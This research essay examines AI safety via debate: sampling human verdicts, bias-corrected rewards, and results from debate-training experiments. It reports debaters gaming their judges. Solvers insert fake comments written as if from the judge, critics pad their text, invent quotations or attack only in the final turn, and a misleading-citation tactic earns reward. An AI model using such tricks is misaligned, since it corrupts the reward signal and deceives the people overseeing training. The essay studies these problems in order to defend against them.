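Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the judging probability should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, capped at 1. Suppose easy and hard debates are equally common, and the learned judge agrees with humans on 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. If humans judge 2% of each kind, the variance is 20.4. With the same number of verdicts, the best split is to judge 0.75% of the easy debates and 3.25% of the hard ones, which lowers the variance to 14.8.

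In practice, the developer has to estimate the errors. If the learned judge gives a debater probability q of winning and its probabilities are accurate, the expected squared error is 4q(1 − q). An evenly balanced debate should then be about five times as likely to be judged by a human as one where q is 99%.

But the learned judge's confidence can be misplaced, probably most often when arguments are misleading. Suppose 5% of debates contain a tactic that makes the judge confident even though it agrees with humans on only 40% of them. If confident scores lower the chance of human judging to 0.1%, these debates alone add 120 to the variance, more than twice the variance of plain scaled rewards. Humans would judge about five of these debates in a run of 100,000, and each correction could be as large as 2,000.

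A floor on the judging probability limits the damage. If humans judge at least 1% of every kind of debate, the tactic adds 12 to the variance and humans judge about 50 of the debates that contain it. One way to set this floor is to average each probability from the uncertainty rule with a uniform 2% rate. In the example with easy and hard debates, this raises the variance from 14.8 to only 16.4.

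Survey data show why selection probabilities need a floor. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a model that was trained on a small dataset and estimated its own uncertainty poorly. Choosing people to survey according to that uncertainty gave noisier results than choosing them uniformly at random, because some selection probabilities were extremely small. A method that adjusted the balance between uncertainty-based and uniform sampling did better than either.

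The best mix may be mostly uniform sampling. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the median best mix was 75% uniform and 25% uncertainty sampling. In related work in 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people about the clips on which several reward predictors disagreed most, but on some tasks choosing clips at random worked better.

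### Where the correction comes from

Statisticians developed the formula for data with missing values. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses it to estimate averages from a few real labels and many predictions, and identifies it as essentially the augmented inverse propensity weighting estimator, which adds predictions to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If every item is equally likely to be labelled, the formula becomes prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one.

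Estimators of this kind are called doubly robust because they give the right average if either the selection probabilities or the predictions are right. This offers some protection when judges abandon debates. Suppose they abandon long debates so often that humans judge them at half the recorded rate. The average corrected reward is then f + 0.5·(v − f), halfway between the learned judge's score f and the human verdict v. If v is −0.2 and f is −0.18, the debater's reward averages −0.19, whereas a plain scaled reward would average −0.1.

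The protection disappears when both are wrong. If the misleading citations appear in long debates, their effect on the reward is 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4 − 0.6) = +0.1, so the tactic increases the debater's reward. The learned judge therefore helps with accidental gaps in the records, but a debater that can fool it and avoid human judges will still gain reward.

### Uses in training from human and AI feedback

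Developers increasingly train language models on preferences supplied by other models, and several recent methods use a small number of human labels to correct those preferences. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that remains reliable if either the model of human preferences or the reference policy is correct. *DeDPO* (2026) corrects synthetic preferences used to train image generators.

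Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, compare using reliable labels to correct unreliable ones with simply mixing the two. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews using pairs of reviews, and reversed the preferred review in 40% of the pairs to imitate an unreliable AI rater. They then restored the true preference in a random 20% of pairs. A model trained on the mixture of restored and unreliable labels beat its starting point 83.9% of the time. Using the restored labels to correct the others raised this to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from training on only true labels. The result supports correction over mixing, although the "true" labels came from a language model and the errors were random, whereas a debater would look for errors that favour it.

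Frankel and colleagues argue that complete correction can be a mistake when human labels are scarce. They multiply the human correction by a factor a between 0 and 1, which leaves some of the AI rater's bias but reduces the noise. In one experiment, they trained reward models with human labels for 5% of the pairs and AI labels for the rest. The table shows how often the models predicted human preferences correctly.

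| AI rater's agreement with humans | Human labels only | Simple mixture | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Partial correction was the most accurate in every row, and it also led by 1.5 to 2 points when Frankel and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO. In the bottom row, the AI rater agrees with people half the time, so it gives no information about which answer they prefer. The five-point gain there must have some other cause, such as steadier updates. Part of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause.

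In debate, partial correction has a more serious drawback. The misleading citations change the average reward by 0.6 − a, so debaters gain by using them whenever a is below 0.6. The value of a depends on the AI rater's overall bias, the noise and the number of human labels. Suppose the tactic appears in 5% of debates and the learned judge is otherwise unbiased, so its overall bias is 0.05. With 64 verdicts in a batch and an average squared error of 0.4, applying the formula to the average reward gives a = 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.4/64) = 0.29. A debater would then gain an average of 0.31 each time they used the tactic.

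As the tactic spread, the overall bias would grow and the method would raise a, but at the same settings a would pass 0.6 only once the tactic appeared in about 10% of debates. Debaters could therefore keep using the tactic in roughly 10% of debates, or use several rare tactics whose effects on the overall bias were too small to detect. Setting a to 1 removes the reward for every such tactic, however rare, but requires more human verdicts for the same precision.

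## What have experiments with trained debaters shown?

When a language model is the judge, debaters soon learn to exploit it. Having an opponent slows this but doesn't stop it. The main training experiments have not used human verdicts directly in a debater's reward. Apparently, no published experiment has rewarded debaters with scaled human verdicts on a random fraction of debates either, so the case for the 1/p rule still rests on the mathematics.

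### The 2024 self-play study

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model, debated a question about a short story, one defending the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge could read only the passages they quoted. It was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human judgments from earlier debate experiments. The experiment therefore relied on a learned judge alone, with no human verdicts on the trained debaters.

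The debater learned through a version of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the higher-reward output in each pair, rather than through a policy gradient. After two rounds of training, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches, the debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points.

They also trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, which is called consultancy. It convinced the judge 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but the judge became no more accurate. To test whether the models had learned the quirks of one judge, Arnesen and colleagues also used a different model, GPT-4o, as a judge. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater and 0.51 across versions of the consultant. Training without an opponent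 had apparently taught the consultant tricks that worked mainly on the judge it trained against. However, both judges were language models, so a high correlation between them does not show that human judges would have agreed.

In the study, the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read independently written arguments for both answers. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the evidence for both sides, so the study gives little support to the idea that debate works because lies are easy to refute.

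### How quickly do debaters exploit a fixed judge?

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more demanding test. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both roles. As the solver it answered a competition-style maths problem, and as the critic it argued that the answer was wrong. A fixed, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The reward used neither human verdicts nor the problems' known answers, which served only to measure the effects of debate training.

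Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the true answers for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver for matching the known answers. The critic's 2-point gain is small and comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain this gain is, because several attempts at the same problem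 are not independent. Preventing the later fall in accuracy is more useful to a developer than raising the peak, because without known answers the developer cannot tell when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although the critic still wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think debate training leads to such exploitation by default unless developers restrict the players. A word limit can also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which may take more than 150 words.

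A smaller experiment, published in July 2026, had the same trouble. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on easier maths problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the judge and again no human verdicts. The solver's answers improved more with a critic than without one. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge increasingly rejected correct answers after about 50 training steps, or roughly 25,000 debates. The critic had learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems, which they think led the researchers to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. The results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

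These exploits were common, which makes them much easier for human judges to find in a small random sample than a lie told once in 1,000 debates. If a run of 100,000 debates followed the same course as the DeepMind solver, humans judging 2% would have read about 600 debates by the time the fake comments appeared in 90% of solutions. The exploits also seem to work on almost any question. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained on a fifth of the problems, the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them.

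The evidence on noise is less encouraging. In a separate test, Brown-Cohen and Kenton rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it. The critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained only to do that, but it learned to convince the judge very slowly. They suggest that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Every debate in that test produced a reward, whereas with scaled rewards at p = 0.02, only one in fifty does.

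### Stability and dishonest starting points

Irving and colleagues had worried that self-play might cycle between honesty and lying. To look for such cycles, Brown-Cohen and Kenton had solvers and critics from different stages of training debate each other. Both improved at first, the solver until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and there was no clear cycling afterwards. They had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. Each model debated only opponents from slightly earlier or later in training, and the judge scored every debate, so the result does not rule out cycles when verdicts are rare.

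They also tested whether the reward could overcome instructions to be dishonest. When the prompt told the solver to give a wrong answer, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak. After training, it behaved indistinguishably from a solver given the ordinary prompt. This fits the idea that rewards rather than instructions determine how trained debaters argue. But a prompt is easy to override, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not change so readily.

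The results for the critic were less reassuring. Brown-Cohen and Kenton weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of the stronger judge without a reply. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference.

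### Does the opponent need training too?

If an untrained critic were enough, only one debater would have to learn from rare human verdicts. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any models. It had a model write many solutions, critiques and replies, then selected those that a weaker model judge rated highest. This "best-of-N" selection imitates some effects of training and lets researchers improve the solver and the critic separately.

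On coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critiques that most lowered the solver's score made no clear difference to accuracy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton reached the opposite conclusion, because their preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one.

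The two results may not conflict. Arcadia Alignment's main results cover 28 questions, with a choice among at most 20 solutions, so its solver had far fewer chances to find tricks than one that learns over thousands of debates. Training can also carry a trick from one question to another, which selection cannot. A frozen critic may be enough at first and then fail once the solver has learned to beat it, so a developer should probably plan to train both the solver and the critic.

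### How well do model verdicts track the truth?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weak judge reach more accurate verdicts, which a developer could then use as rewards. They did not train any debaters. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with consultancy, in which only the solver argued.

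The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no effect on the other two. In the three successful pairs, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards bad work.

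The critic helped in exactly those pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In one of the other pairs, Elasky and colleagues examined correct verdicts and found that the judge had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, mostly summarising what the two sides had said instead. These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish them as a rule.

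A single critique helped as much as a longer exchange, which would save human time if the result also held for human judges. But these debaters had not been trained against the judge. Such training can lower the judge's accuracy, as it did in the DeepMind runs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the same problem in self-play, where training against model judges that had no correct answer for comparison made answers more convincing but not more correct.

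All of these figures compare a model's verdicts with the truth. But the noise in the corrected reward depends on how often the model agrees with people, which none of these experiments measured on debates by trained debaters. The agreement rates of 90% and 98% in the earlier calculations are therefore still assumptions. If a learned judge were right more often than people, its extra accuracy could add noise, because the correction would pull each of its scores back towards the human verdict.

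### Is the human verdict worth preserving?

Scaling preserves whatever incentives human judges create, so its usefulness depends on how well they judge. The best evidence in favour of human judges comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The study used the same kind of short-story questions as the 2024 study, but people did the judging and, in half of the conditions, the arguing. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team. In the consultancy condition, a single expert argued for an answer that was right half the time.

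| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% |

With human experts, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and the sessions were about a third shorter. With GPT-4, there was no significant difference. One reason is that dishonest GPT-4 consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. Today's models argue much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the results with human debaters are probably a better guide to how debate would work with current models.

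At 84% accuracy, a debater defending the right answer has an expected reward of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, and one defending the wrong answer has −0.68. This is a stronger incentive for honesty than in the running example. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the study. Skilled liars might also have found better tactics with more practice. But many of the judges' mistakes look avoidable. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round.

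An October 2026 study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had less favourable results. Each of its 369 participants read one debate, written by language models, about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The researchers made versions in which one side used one of four rhetorical devices: early framing of the case, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. They gave each device sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the other side, to separate its effect from the effect of being right.

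On average, using a rhetorical device made participants 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually. The researchers kept only debates in which the device changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so jargon or padding may typically have less effect. But they instructed the debaters and did not train them, and training might produce more effective devices.

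A gain of 8.6 percentage points in the chance of winning raises a debater's expected reward by 0.17. In the running example, this would raise dishonest argument's chance of winning from 40% to 48.6%, still far below the 70% for honest argument. On the harder question from earlier, where honest argument won 45% of the time, the same gain would make dishonesty the better choice. An honest debater could also use jargon and padding, but not fallacies. Both debaters would have a reason to learn manipulative rhetoric.

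The participants were also not very accurate. They chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, for an average of 52%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers attribute the 22-point gap to speaking order. However, each of the four stories was debated in only one order, so the figures compare two stories with two others, and some of the gap may reflect harder cases. The task was also hard by design, because the innocent suspect was the one that readers of the original story had most often thought guilty.

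Judges who noticed the manipulation resisted it better. The 88 participants who could say which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. These are correlations, so training judges to look for tricks or physical evidence might not help as much.

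*This House Debates AI*, another 2026 study, suggests that polish alone does not decide human verdicts. A language model debated human experts, and five people rated each debate. The model generally scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same for evidence and convincingness. It won 51.2% of its debates. However, the raters were judging who debated better, so their verdicts don't show whether they could tell who was right.

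Working conditions probably explain much of the gap between 84% and 52%. Michael and colleagues' judges decided many debates, questioned the debaters, asked for more rounds when they were unsure, and learned the right answer after each session. Participants in the detective study judged one fixed debate in about 15 minutes. A developer who has only a few debates judged can provide better conditions for each. With 500 hours of judging time, for example, judges could spend 30 minutes on 1% of debates instead of 15 minutes on 2%. This would roughly double the variance of the scaled reward, but averaging over more debates can reduce that noise, which it can't do for a bias in the verdicts.

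No experiment has yet trained debaters against human judges long enough to show what tricks they would discover. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the process prevents this. Human judges have an advantage over a frozen model because they can learn to recognise a new trick, but only if someone points it out. For now, the human verdict is worth preserving where judges have time, training and feedback. Without these, it may be no better a training target than a good model's verdict.

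### Tolerating a few systematic errors

Debate might still work if human judges were reliably wrong about a small share of questions. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a rule for this case. Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to a small fraction ε of the total. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human's answer with any other.

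If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when some argument for her claim would survive errors in any fraction ε of human answers. An argument that depends on one narrow kind of judgment would fail because Bob could reject every question of that kind, so Alice needs several independent lines of support. One reader of the proposal objected that this requirement may be too strict, because the questions relevant to any single topic could all fit within ε, and Bob could then reject all of them.

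UK AISI considers the choice of questions to be the main problem. Humans may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer their disputes towards that 1%. If 40% of the disputes that reached a human were about those questions, the human would be wrong in 40% of disputes. The human error rate therefore has to be small on the questions that debaters raise.

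Random judging could help measure that rate, because the selected debates are a fair sample of what trained debaters do. Suppose a panel of experts spent several hours on each of 200 randomly selected debates and disagreed with the ordinary verdict in ten of them. The estimated error rate would be 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. This assumes the experts are right, and the developer would have to repeat the check as the debaters changed.

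### The smallest useful experiment

An experiment on scaled rewards should give every method the same number of human verdicts. It could use the short-story questions, because people can judge them and the right answers are known. The first debater would choose which of two answers to defend, and the second would criticise it. The main measure would be how often the first debater chose the right answer to questions it had not seen in training.

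| Method | Debates | Use of 2,000 human verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full judging | 2,000 | Reward every debate | +1 or −1 |
| Scaled sampling | 100,000 | Reward a random 2% | +50 or −50 if judged, otherwise 0 |
| Learned judge alone | 100,000 | Train the judge | The judge's score |
| Corrected reward | 100,000 | Correct the scores, then train the judge | The score plus 50 times the error on judged debates |

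All four methods should start from the same model and leave out group normalisation, which would cancel the factor 1/p. People should also judge a random 2% of debates throughout training in the method that uses only the learned judge, so that it differs from the corrected reward only in lacking the correction.

The theory predicts that scaled sampling will do about as well as full judging, but no better. The learned judge should improve the debaters fastest at first, but its scores may then drift from human verdicts. The corrected reward should keep most of the early gain without the drift, as long as the learned judge usually agrees with people.

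A short run might be too short for debaters to find a weakness in the judge, so the experimenters should plant one. For example, they could make the learned judge overrate any speech claiming that the judge is already convinced. Such claims should spread when debaters are trained with the learned judge alone, but not under the corrected reward, unless the claims also impress people. If they spread anyway, the training software is probably distorting the reward, or there are too few human verdicts to outweigh chance.

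The experimenters could first use a strong language model in place of the human judges. This would let them run the earlier check for bias in the training software and find out whether 2,000 verdicts are enough for debaters to learn anything measurable. That may be too few, since the 2024 study used several times as many pairs of speeches.

The human stage would be affordable for a research group. The detective study paid participants at most $5 per one-verdict session, so 2,000 verdicts per run would cost up to $10,000. Testing four methods with three runs each would cost up to $120,000, excluding computing. With 1,000 test questions, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 2 points. That is too large to detect a gain as small as the one in the DeepMind experiment, but it should be small enough to detect a method that fails outright.
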